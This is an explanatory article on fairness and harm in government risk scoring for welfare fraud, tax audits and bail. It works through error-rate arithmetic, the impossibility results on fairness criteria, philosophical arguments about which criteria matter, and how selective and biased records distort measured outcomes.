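# Fairness and harm in government risk scoring: criminal justice, welfare and fraud detection

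## How public bodies score people for risk, and how the scores are judged

Government risk scoring uses a formula or computer program to rank people, or the claims and tax returns they submit, by the estimated chance of something an authority wants to prevent, expressed as a risk score. Courts and probation services score defendants and prisoners for the chance of rearrest, some police forces score people for the chance of violence, benefit agencies score claims for fraud or error, and tax authorities score returns for underpaid tax. Parole officials in Illinois consulted statistical tables of this kind in the 1930s, before computers. The scale of risk scoring has grown since then, as has the share of systems in which software derives the weight of each fact from past records.

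### From past cases to a decision

People who have just claimed Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, and since May 2022 it has run requests through a trained model. DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, sets out the steps a request goes through, as does *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog.

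DWP started from past requests, each labelled with its recorded outcome, fraudulent or not. The model learns to predict this label from characteristics of the claim. For each new request, it returns a probability of fraud. If this score is above a set threshold, DWP flags the request, pauses the payment and passes the case to a caseworker for human review. The caseworker does not see the score or know that a model made the referral. The same queue also contains a control sample of requests that DWP picks at random and checks in the same way. The claimant gets her money late or, if the caseworker refuses the request, not at all, though she may ask again. DWP adds the result to the past cases it uses to retrain the model.

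*Tax Enforcement* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, covers tax returns that claim refundable credits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays out these credits even where they exceed the tax owed. The IRS first applied fixed rules to each return and checked the children listed on it against two outside databases, one of child support and custody orders and one linking newborns to their parents. A model built from past audits then scored the returns that broke a rule. The IRS audited these from the highest score down until it had filled its planned workload. Audit capacity therefore determined the cutoff score, which would have been lower in a year with more auditors.

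The IRS runs these audits by post, mostly before it pays the refund, and freezes the credit until the audit ends. If the taxpayer never answers, the IRS withholds the money and records the audit as a "change", the same entry it uses when it has shown a return to be wrong. Between 25% and 36% of the audits chosen this way closed without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, so labels drawn from these records don't separate taxpayers who never replied from those whose returns were shown to be wrong. The IRS replaced the scoring model in 2024.

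At American bail hearings, the label is usually a new arrest or a missed court date in the records of defendants whom judges released earlier. The inputs include age, past convictions and past failures to appear. Many of these tools are points tables. Researchers fit the weights to old cases once, and a clerk adds up the points. The score typically falls into a band such as low, moderate or high, and here the judge does see it, along with the rest of the file. The consequence is release, release with conditions, or jail.

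Bail is also the clearest example of a gap in the data that affects all three settings. A person in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records don't show whether defendants whom earlier judges detained would have appeared if released. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because outcomes can be observed only in some cases, and earlier decisions determine which ones. Similarly, if nobody checked a benefit claim, the records don't show whether it was valid.

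Officials and critics tend to use "algorithms" for fixed rules, data matching and trained models alike, which hides differences that matter when working out what went wrong in a given case. A fixed rule is a condition somebody wrote down, such as that two tax returns may not claim the same child, so anyone who can read a bad rule can object to it. Data matching compares records about the same person in two or more datasets and picks out disagreements. It fails when one of the records is stale or incomplete. According to GAO, the IRS concluded in 2011 that the child support registry was too unreliable to justify correcting returns without an audit, but kept using it to choose whom to audit. A trained model takes its weights from labelled past cases, so it reproduces whatever is wrong with the labels, and it may rely on patterns that nobody has stated. Several of the worst scandals in this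 field involved rules and matching but no machine learning.

Leaving a fact out of the inputs does not remove its influence. The law forbids discrimination on protected characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and most agencies keep most of them out of their models. But another input, called a proxy, may carry much the same information, as a postcode can for ethnicity. The IRS does not collect data on race, but researchers estimate that it audits Black taxpayers at higher rates than others.

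### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 (true positives) | 490 (false positives) | 610 |
| Not flagged | 80 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

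All the usual measures come from this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- The base rate is the share of the group for whom the outcome is true: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- The catch rate (also called the true positive rate) is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags: 120 of 200, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags: 490 of 9,800, or 5%.
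- The false positive share divides the same 490 by everybody, honest or not: 4.9%. The two figures lie close together here only because nearly everyone is honest. In a group where half the claims were fraudulent, a 5% false positive rate would give a false positive share of 2.5%.
- The hit rate (also precision, or positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right: 120 of 610, or about 20%.

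A false positive rate of 5% means that the model flags 5% of honest claims. In this example, those claims make up about four in five flags, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. The model is still useful, since the 610 claims it flags include 120 frauds, while 610 claims chosen at random would include about 12. Plain accuracy, the share of all claims sorted correctly, does not show any of this. The model's accuracy is 94.3%, but a model that never flagged anyone would score 98%.

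If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate, the hit rate is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The hit rate therefore changes with the base rate, even if the model gets no better or worse at telling cases apart. Real base rates vary widely. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), 2 in 100 State Pension claims are overpaid, compared with 33 in 100 for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. A model that looked for overpayments of any kind, with the catch rate and false positive rate above, would have a hit rate of 20% for State Pension and 86% for Pension Credit.

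A hit rate should be compared with the error rate in a random control sample. DWP's Targeted Case Review, a large programme that uses data-derived rules to select existing Universal Credit claims for checking, found that 20% of the claims it reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect. The figure was 24% in the random sample behind DWP's annual statistics, so random selection appears to have done better than targeting. DWP told the NAO that the two exercises are hard to compare because the targeted reviews look for larger errors, while the random sample counts any error of 10p or more. This explanation is reasonable, and it exposes a weakness of the hit rate, which gives a trivial error the same weight as a large fraud.

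Random checks are also the main way to learn about the cases a model misses (the bottom row of the table), but the people doing the checks can miss cases too. GAO noted that when the IRS adjusted its research audits for what examiners had failed to find, its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport each year rose from $145 billion to $278 billion for tax years 2014 to 2016. An agency that computes its catch rate from detected fraud alone will overestimate that rate.

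Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 80 missed frauds but add to the 490 wrong flags, and raising it would do the reverse. Only better information about the claims can reduce both kinds of error.

### Comparing groups

Fairness criteria apply these measures to two or more groups and ask whether some of them match. Divide the same 10,000 claims between two groups with different base rates, and let the model have the same catch rate and false positive rate in each:

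| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 96 | 24 |
| Wrong flags | 192 | 298 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False positive share | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Share of group flagged | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Hit rate | 33% | 7% |

This model meets the standard of equalised odds, which requires false positive rates and catch rates to be the same in every group. An honest person is therefore equally likely to be flagged whichever group they belong to. The model fails statistical parity (also called demographic parity), which requires the agency to flag the same proportion of each group. Statistical parity ignores who committed fraud, which is an objection to it if the labels are accurate. If they are inaccurate, ignoring them is a large part of its appeal.

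Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated if a given value corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group. For example, if 30 in 100 group A claims with a certain score prove fraudulent, 30 in 100 group B claims with that score do too. Without calibration, an official relying on the score would have to interpret it differently for different people. When only the flags are available, hit rates are a rough substitute. In the table, a flag is right one time in three for group A and about one time in thirteen for group B. Where base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot in general meet all the criteria, even though each seems like a minimum that any decent system should meet.

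### Who pays for the errors

Coming under suspicion harms the 490 honest claimants in the example, even when the check clears them quickly. They have to find documents, explain themselves to the state, and wait. DWP puts the median delay at one day for advances that its model flags and a caseworker then approves. That is a brief delay, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and the people affected asked for the advance because they were short of money. A family whose tax credit the IRS has frozen waits until the audit is over.

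Some of them lose money as well as time. A reviewer may wrongly refuse their claim, or they may miss out on a refund because a letter went to an old address. In criminal justice, people can lose their liberty, and a defendant held in jail for a few weeks before trial can lose a job or a home whatever the verdict. These harms depend at least as much on what happens after the flag as on the model. The same 490 errors would do far more harm if each stopped a family's income than if each led to a phone call.

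Unequal burden is a separate harm. It concerns how wrong flags are distributed across groups, and it can be serious even when each wrong flag does little harm on its own. Members of a group that a model flags too often will spend more time answering requests for evidence, year after year, and may reasonably conclude that the state regards them as cheats.

The 80 missed frauds also do harm. In welfare and tax, missed fraud takes money from the public purse, and so from other claimants and taxpayers. In bail or parole decisions, someone given a low score may go on to assault another person. Whoever sets the threshold makes a political judgement, knowingly or not, about how many paused payments are worth accepting to stop one fraud. In the example, about four payments are paused for each fraud stopped.

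### The case for scoring

Agencies that use scores point first to their large losses from fraud and error. DWP estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in the year to March 2026, or 3.2% of benefit spending. It attributes 2.2 percentage points of that to fraud (including cases of suspected intent), 0.6 to claimants' honest mistakes and 0.4 to officials' mistakes. In the United States, GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) put federal agencies' estimated improper payments at $186 billion for fiscal 2025, about $153 billion of it overpayments. Much of that total is error, and it excludes some programmes; GAO (2026) puts fraud alone at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. All these figures are uncertain because fraud is often hidden. *Countering Fraud in Social Benefit Programmes*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, acknowledges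 that fraud is hard to measure but still recommends that governments aim their checks at the highest risks, partly to spare everyone else from being checked.

The obvious alternative to risk scoring is to check everyone, and British figures give a rough idea of the cost. DWP spent about £358 million on Targeted Case Review over three years and reviewed 1.15 million claims, or roughly £310 a claim. At that rate, reviewing each of the 24.3 million people it pays once would cost about £7.5 billion, slightly more than the department's running costs in 2024-25. The true figure may be a good deal lower, since a pension is presumably cheaper to check than a Universal Credit claim. Checking everyone also burdens honest claimants. Before DWP had the model and its other data-driven controls, it required every Universal Credit claimant who wanted an advance to attend an appointment in person first.

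The remaining argument for scoring is that officials without scores also make mistakes and discriminate. DWP attributes £1.2 billion of underpayments in the same year to official error. An official with no score still has to pick whom to investigate, and picking from tip-offs, habit or a feeling about a name or an accent leaves much less for an auditor to examine. This is a good reply to anyone who compares a scoring system with perfect justice. But to show that a particular score picks people better, or more fairly, than the officials or the lottery it replaced, an agency has to measure both.

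OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025) reported that 69% of tax authorities used AI in 2023, up from 9% in 2016. OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) found that uptake was strongest in detecting fraud and evasion. On 24 August 2026 the US Justice Department launched a National Fraud Detection Center. DOJ's *Department of Justice Announces Launch of National Fraud Detection Center* (2026) describes it as a prosecutor-led team from many agencies that will use embedded analysts and shared technology to generate criminal leads, but does not mention risk scores.

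## Proofs that fairness criteria conflict, and arguments about which one matters

Researchers on test bias had noticed by 1976 that two attractive definitions of a fair test almost always conflict, though Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, thinks later writers mostly overlooked their work. The conflict became widely known forty years later through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score for American defendants. Journalists objected that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and the company replied that its high scores were right about equally often for both groups. Simple algebra shows why both claims can be true.

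### An identity that links the rates

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived an equation connecting the base rate, the hit rate and the two error rates. Suppose a tool with catch rate *c* and hit rate *h* is used on a group of *N* people with base rate *p*.

1. The outcome is true for *pN* people. The tool flags a share *c* of them, which makes *pcN* correct flags.
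2. Correct flags are a share *h* of all flags, so there are *pcN*/*h* flags in total.
3. The remaining flags are wrong. Their number is *pcN*/*h* − *pcN*, or *pcN* × (1 − *h*)/*h*.
4. The false positive rate *f* divides these wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people for whom the outcome is false. *N* cancels out:

*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *h*)/*h*] × *c*

This is the earlier formula for the hit rate, solved for *f* and with *p* in place of *b*. It holds for any set of flags, whether a trained model, a points table or a suspicious clerk produced them. If two groups have the same *h* and *c* but different base rates, *f* has to differ as well. Suppose a tool has a hit rate and a catch rate of 70% in each of two groups of defendants:

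| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a new arrest | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| With no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Group A has a higher false positive rate because it has more wrong flags and fewer people who could be wrongly flagged. To lower that rate to 12.9% while keeping the hit rate at 70%, the tool's catch rate in group A would have to fall to 30%. If the catch rate stayed at 70% instead, the hit rate would have to rise to 84.5%, well above group B's.

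Chouldechova also worked out how this affects punishment. If every flagged defendant gets the same added penalty, then among defendants who would not have been rearrested, the gap in average added penalty between the two groups is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a penalty of twelve extra months, these defendants serve an average of 3.6 extra months in group A and 1.5 in group B.

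### The theorem about scores

The identity concerns flags, and so depends on a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, read as probabilities between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: calibration as defined earlier, with the added requirement that the score equal the observed frequency.
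- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome is false have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equalised odds from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else.

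The proof starts from a consequence of calibration. If ten people score 0.3, three of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to three. Across a whole group, then, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome. Let *x* be the average score of people for whom the outcome is false and *y* the average for people for whom it is true. The average score in the group is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, and calibration makes this equal to *p*. Rearranged:

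(1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. With a base rate of 50%, the equation gives *x* = 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 30%, it gives *x* = 3/7 × (1 − *y*). Both equations can hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two groups share one equation, which has many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

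More data would not remove the conflict unless it made prediction perfect, because the proof already assumes that the scorer knows the true probability for every combination of recorded facts. The proof applies equally to a judge's private estimates. Asking only for near-equality helps little, since Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. Flags allow one further exception, because if no flag is wrong, the identity gives a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if the tool misses some cases.

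### What the proofs leave open

Neither result prevents an agency from improving on several criteria at once. Suppose the tool in the table had started with a hit rate of only 60% in group A, with everything else the same. The false positive rate in group A would have been 46.7%. If better information about group A then raised its hit rate to 70%, the gap in hit rates would close and the gap in false positive rates would halve, from 34 percentage points to 17. If still better information raised hit rates and catch rates to 90% in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 10% in group A and 4.3% in the other group.

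The size of the conflict also depends on how far apart the base rates are. If the base rates are 32% and 30%, and both groups have hit and catch rates of 70%, the false positive rates are 14.1% and 12.9%, a gap so small that few people would see a dilemma.

An agency can meet some of the criteria together. If it gives up calibration, for example, it can have equalised odds, as in the table of fraud flags in the previous section. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose "spanning", a condition weaker than calibration that keeps some of its attractions and is compatible with equalised odds in non-trivial cases. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* lists such relaxations as one kind of response to the proofs and ranking some criteria above others as another. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a ranking. Mathematics can't supply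 one, so philosophers and lawyers took up the dispute.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

Much of that dispute depends on a statistical effect called inframarginality. Suppose a benefit agency has calibrated scores and checks every claim that scores 20% or more, wherever the claimant lives. The only difference between northern and southern claims is how risky the riskier half of each group is.

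| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scoring 5% | 100 | 100 |
| Claims above the threshold | 100, all scoring 25% | 100, all scoring 60% |
| Base rate | 15% | 32.5% |
| Correct flags | 25 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 75 | 40 |
| Hit rate | 25% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 44% (75 of 170) | 30% (40 of 135) |

The agency uses one threshold for everybody, and would also have flagged a southern claim scoring 25%, had there been one. The rates in the last two rows differ because the groups' risks are distributed differently, though someone who saw only those rows might conclude that the agency pursues northerners on weaker evidence. A double standard would show up in cases near the threshold, whereas hit rates and false positive rates also average in people far from it.

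The effect can also hide a double standard. Suppose the agency flagged northerners' claims at scores of 30% or more, but southerners' claims only at 40% or more. If half the flagged northern claims scored 30% and half scored 50%, while all the flagged southern claims scored 40%, both groups would have a hit rate of 40%.

With a calibrated score and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate usually has the higher false positive rate. Long writes that this is always so, but in the table the South has more than twice the North's base rate and a lower false positive rate.

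### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further than Long and argues that fairness requires almost none of the usual criteria. In his thought experiment, everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then enters one of two rooms, also at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The best method is to read the label, use it as the score, and predict heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden's argument runs:

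1. If a perfectly fair method of prediction can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. Reading the labels is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
3. Reading the labels can violate every statistical criterion in common use except calibration, even when both rooms have the same base rate.
4. Therefore fairness requires none of these criteria, except perhaps calibration.

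To support the third step, he puts 20 people in each of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. He assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
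| Hit rate | 75% | 60% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Average score, heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

This is inframarginality again. Room B's coins are harder to predict, so predictions about them are wrong more often. The example also shows the limits of the equal-base-rate exception in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the criteria, but they don't guarantee that an accurate score will meet them.

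Hedden considers the objection that the method looks fair only because nobody acts on its predictions. He replies that, if so, the criteria should apply to decisions rather than predictions, and that attaching prizes to the predictions would not make them unfair to either room.

A more serious objection is that Hedden's rooms are unlike races, because society does not sort people into rooms by ancestry and a room has no effect on anyone's coin. Hedden agrees, but answers that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what fairness always requires. He is right, but this does not settle whether the criteria matter for real systems. According to a reply to Hedden that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary, the criteria are not necessary for every system, but his reasoning does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use, and the criteria might be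 necessary for some of these. Hedden also allows that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, so his view is compatible with an auditor treating a gap in error rates as a reason to look further.

The coin case does not count against calibration, but calibration is easy to satisfy. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a tool could give every defendant in group A a score of 50% and every defendant in group B a score of 30%, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated. A court using a single threshold of 40% would then detain all of group A and none of group B. Hedden and Long both say that calibration is not sufficient for fairness, and Long adds that people may object to a tool that is less accurate than it needs to be.

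Calibration can also clash with leaving protected characteristics out of the inputs. Hedden gives a version in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. Scores can then be calibrated only if they depend on the room. He would keep calibration and give up the ban on using group membership. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), gives an example from her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men so readily that three past arrests meant little, while three arrests of a white man were a bad sign. A tool that ignored race would therefore overstate the Black man's risk relative to the white man's.

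Others doubt that even calibration is necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen points out in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and he sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

### Does a false positive rate measure anyone's risk?

Long's argument is about decisions, so it doesn't depend on coins. He starts from the threshold. On the simplest model, an agency should flag a person when the chance of the outcome exceeds

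cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a missed case)

A court that counts a needless detention as three times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again should detain only defendants whose chance of a new arrest is above 75%. Long accepts that real cases are more complicated, since detention may violate rights as well as cause harm, but he thinks a fair threshold still gives everyone's interests their proper weight. He defends calibration on the same grounds. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of a new arrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and a court detains everyone who scores 8. A Black defendant with that score then faces a 40% chance of needless detention, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The court has in effect set a lower threshold for Black defendants, perhaps without knowing it.

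Against equal false positive rates, Long offers the case of a teacher who marks essays from two discussion sections. Section 1 has 20 essays that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. When the teacher gives a B, it is right 80% of the time in both sections. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. Among students who deserved an A, 10% got a B in section 1 and 40% in section 2. One of the unlucky students in section 2, Filbert, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section. Long thinks the complaint fails:

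1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to wish they had belonged to the other group.
2. If a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to wish this, nobody can complain of unfair procedure on the basis of that difference.
3. If nobody can complain on that basis, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.
4. Therefore unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair to a group.

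Filbert's essay would have received the same mark in section 1. If the teacher had marked section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, its false positive rate would have been 15%, still far below section 2's. But Filbert might then have done worse there, so he would have had good reason to stay in section 2.

The argument is convincing for discussion sections, because moving Filbert to another section would not change his essay. It is weaker for race, because a Black defendant who had grown up white might well have had fewer arrests and so a lower score. He therefore has a reason to wish he had belonged to the other group, though Long could reply that this reason comes from policing, not from the false positive rate.

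The example also assumes its conclusion by setting the hit rates equal. A teacher who misreads one in ten A essays and one in ten B essays in both sections would also be treating the sections alike. Her false positive rates would be equal, at 10%, but her hit rates would differ, with 9 of 11 Bs correct in section 1 and 18 of 19 in section 2. In the original example, 40% of section 2's A essays get a B. If that teacher marks everyone in the same way, section 2's A essays must look more like B essays than section 1's do, and it is reasonable to ask why.

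Long's other main argument is that if unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves, there would always be some reason of fairness to raise the threshold for the group with the higher rate. Suppose a high score brought a cash grant meant to keep people out of trouble. Equalising false positive rates would then mean refusing the grant to some Black defendants while paying it to white defendants with the same risk. Long concludes that there is not always such a reason, so unequal rates are not unfair in themselves. A defender of equal error rates could answer that the standard applies to burdens and not to benefits. That answers the grant example but not the example of Filbert's grades, where Long sees no reason to mark section 2 more generously just because fewer of its essays deserved an A.

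Many people still feel that two harmless people should face the same risk of detention whatever their race. Long traces this intuition to a different situation, where we already know who is harmless. For example, if 50 men and 100 women are all known to be short enough for a caving trip with 120 places, fairness requires a lottery that gives each of them the same one-in-five chance of missing out. A court deciding on bail cannot hold such a lottery because it does not know which defendants are harmless.

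Long thinks false positive rates still matter indirectly. Where a court needlessly detains a large share of a community's harmless members, each further detention may do more damage to families and neighbourhoods. That would justify a higher threshold for detaining members of that group, because errors harm them more. He thinks pretrial detention may well be worse for Black defendants for this reason, and he suspects most of it should be abolished.

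### Error rates as grounds for suspicion

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends comparisons of error rates, though more modestly than the journalists who popularized them. Hellman argues that calibration and equal hit rates concern how confident an official should be about a person with a given score, while fairness mostly concerns how the official treats that person. How to treat the person depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For example, a doctor who thinks a baby may have been exposed to rabies knows to treat the baby without knowing how likely exposure is, because failing to treat rabies is much worse than treating a baby who doesn't need it.

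Her preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is the share of true cases that a tool misses. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts, by tradition, would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. The ratio therefore reflects a policy about which mistakes matter more. A court that applied the airport's policy to Black defendants and the traditional one to white defendants would be discriminating, and different ratios for different groups suggest that something similar is happening.

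She illustrates the pattern with an exam. An A is correct about equally often for women and men (75% and 76%), and so is a C (70% and 72%).

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, got an A | 60 | 16 |
| Prepared, got a C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, got an A | 20 | 5 |
| Unprepared, got a C | 14 | 57 |

Most prepared men got a C, and most unprepared women got an A, so equal hit rates do not seem enough to establish fairness.

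But Hellman concedes that an unequal ratio of error rates gives reason to suspect the exam is unfair but does not prove it, because of inframarginality. A policy on how to weigh errors applies to people against whom the evidence is equally strong, while a group's error rates combine strong cases with weak ones. In the coin example, the false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A and equal to it in room B, even though errors were weighed the same way in both.

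Critics can also challenge Hellman's separation of belief from action. Long's example of a miscalibrated score of 8 shows that when officials act on a score, a false belief about a group leads directly to worse treatment. Hellman accepts that accurate beliefs often matter for decisions, and that a test that is less accurate for one group may be unfair to that group, depending on the direction of the errors. These concessions make it hard to dismiss calibration as a question of belief alone.

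Hellman would look into two possible problems when the ratio is unequal. The data may be wrong in a way that disadvantages one group, in which case the gap justifies spending money on better data. Or the data may be accurate and the tool may compound an earlier injustice. If people who leave school early reoffend more often, and Black pupils left early because their schools were worse, a tool that uses schooling penalises them for the state's earlier mistreatment. A parole board also compounds an injustice when it counts childhood abuse against a prisoner. She thinks this gives officials a reason to hesitate, though not always a decisive one.

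The legal scholar Aziz Huq would judge a tool by its net effect on the whole minority group, including members it spares from crime. Hellman uses the exam example to reply that unprepared men who never sat the exam benefit if undeserved Cs make prepared men weaker competition, but this does nothing for the prepared men who got those Cs. This reply works for fairness between the people scored, but a government deciding whether to use the tool at all also has to consider the victims of crime.

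### When base rates come from injustice

Hedden and Long mostly take base rates as given, which invites the objection that an unjust society produced them. Mayson agrees that it did, but still argues against equalising error rates. She says all prediction works like a mirror held up to the past, and she distinguishes two reasons why the reflection may be unequal.

One problem is that arrest records exaggerate the racial difference in offending if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. Correcting a score for this would require knowing the size of the exaggeration, which almost nobody does. Equalising error rates measured against the same records doesn't solve the problem, because the distorted records also determine what counts as an error. Mayson proposes predicting something that the records capture better, such as arrest for serious violence, or not predicting at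 all.

The other is a real difference in offending that grew out of segregation and poverty. Her argument in this case runs:

1. The purpose of a risk score is to sort people by risk, so people with the same risk should get the same classification.
2. Where base rates differ, equalising error rates will usually require different thresholds for different races. A court might flag white defendants from 15% and Black defendants only from 25%, and would then flag a white defendant with a 20% risk but not a Black one.
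3. The only justification for this is that people with the same eventual outcome should be treated alike, and nobody knows the outcome when the score is set.
4. Therefore a demand for equal error rates rejects risk assessment itself, and anyone who wants to reject it should say so openly.

She also raises the practical concern that equalising error rates does not equalise the number of errors. If equalising the rates makes a tool less accurate, the extra mistakes may fall mainly on Black communities. Closing the gap in false positive rates may also widen the gap in missed cases. She acknowledges that whether either happens depends on the figures.

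The third step is the weakest. Equal error rates are averages over many people, which a designer can estimate from past cases, so asking for them doesn't require a court to know any one person's future. Hellman also denies that equal risk is all that should count when some people's risk results from earlier mistreatment. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) wants the field to move from formal to substantive fairness and to ask mainly how algorithms can support equitable reforms.

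Mayson proposes changing what happens after someone is flagged. Where the data are sound, she would have courts respond to high risk with support where possible, and with restraint only when necessary. In the example of groups A and B, the 150 people wrongly flagged in group A would then get help they don't need instead of being needlessly detained. Hellman also thinks unequal false positive rates would matter much less if a high score led to services. The false positive rates in the example would still be 30% and 12.9%. The remedy is harder to apply to benefits and tax, where the agency still has to decide whether to pay a claim it suspects is false.

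## Why official records are poor evidence of who offended or cheated

An error rate compares flags with outcomes. The examples so far have stated the outcomes, but real agencies take them from their own records of arrests, audits and investigations. Those records depend on whom officials chose to look at, so a measured error rate can be badly wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

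Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical written records. Half come to court with a relative who offers them a place to live, and 10% of this half would be arrested again if released. For the other half, the figure is 40%. Judges release the first half and jail the second. The court then has data on 500 released defendants, 50 of whom were arrested again, so a model trained only on the written records and these outcomes would estimate a 10% risk for all 1,000. The true figure is 25%. If the court relied on the model and released everyone, it would expect 100 of them to be arrested again, but the actual number would be 250.

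The judges' own mistakes are just as hard to count. They jailed 300 of the 750 defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, a false positive rate of 40%, but none of those 300 decisions appears in the data as an error.

Benefit and tax agencies have selective labels too, but they can check a random sample of the claims they would otherwise leave unchecked, as DWP does with its control sample of advances. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, so researchers rely instead on statistical corrections, which require assumptions about the people in jail.

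### Arrests and findings as labels

Agencies often treat cases they never investigated as if nothing were wrong with them. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom have made false claims. Investigators check a random 10% of group A and a random 30% of group B, and never make a mistake. The agency then tests a tool that flags 60 of the 100 false claims and 90 of the 900 honest ones in each group.

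| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 100 |
| False claims on record | 10 | 30 |
| Base rate on record | 1% | 3% |
| True hit rate | 40% | 40% |
| Hit rate on record | 4% | 12% |
| True false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate on record | 14.5% | 13.6% |

Group B appears to cheat three times as often as group A only because investigators checked it three times as often. The records also distort the tool's error rates. They make the tool seem slightly too hard on group A, which officials mostly left alone, because so many correct flags there point to fraud that nobody found and are counted as mistakes. An auditor worried about group B would therefore be reassured. Dividing the frauds found by the claims checked corrects the fraud rates, giving 10% for both groups, but only because the checks were random. If investigators had chosen claims that looked suspicious,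 the checked claims would not represent the rest.

Labels can also record guilt that nobody established. The IRS, for example, counts unanswered audits as changes. According to GAO, IRS officials said their research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Suppose the IRS audits 100 returns from each of two groups, and 50 in each group are wrong. If 10% of the taxpayers with correct returns in the first group don't reply, and 30% in the second, the records will show 55 changes for the first group and 65 for the second.

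Checking police records against actual offending requires a source other than the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use across Oakland, California, by combining data on drug use from a national health survey with a synthetic population that resembled the city's residents. Estimated use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density. But drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

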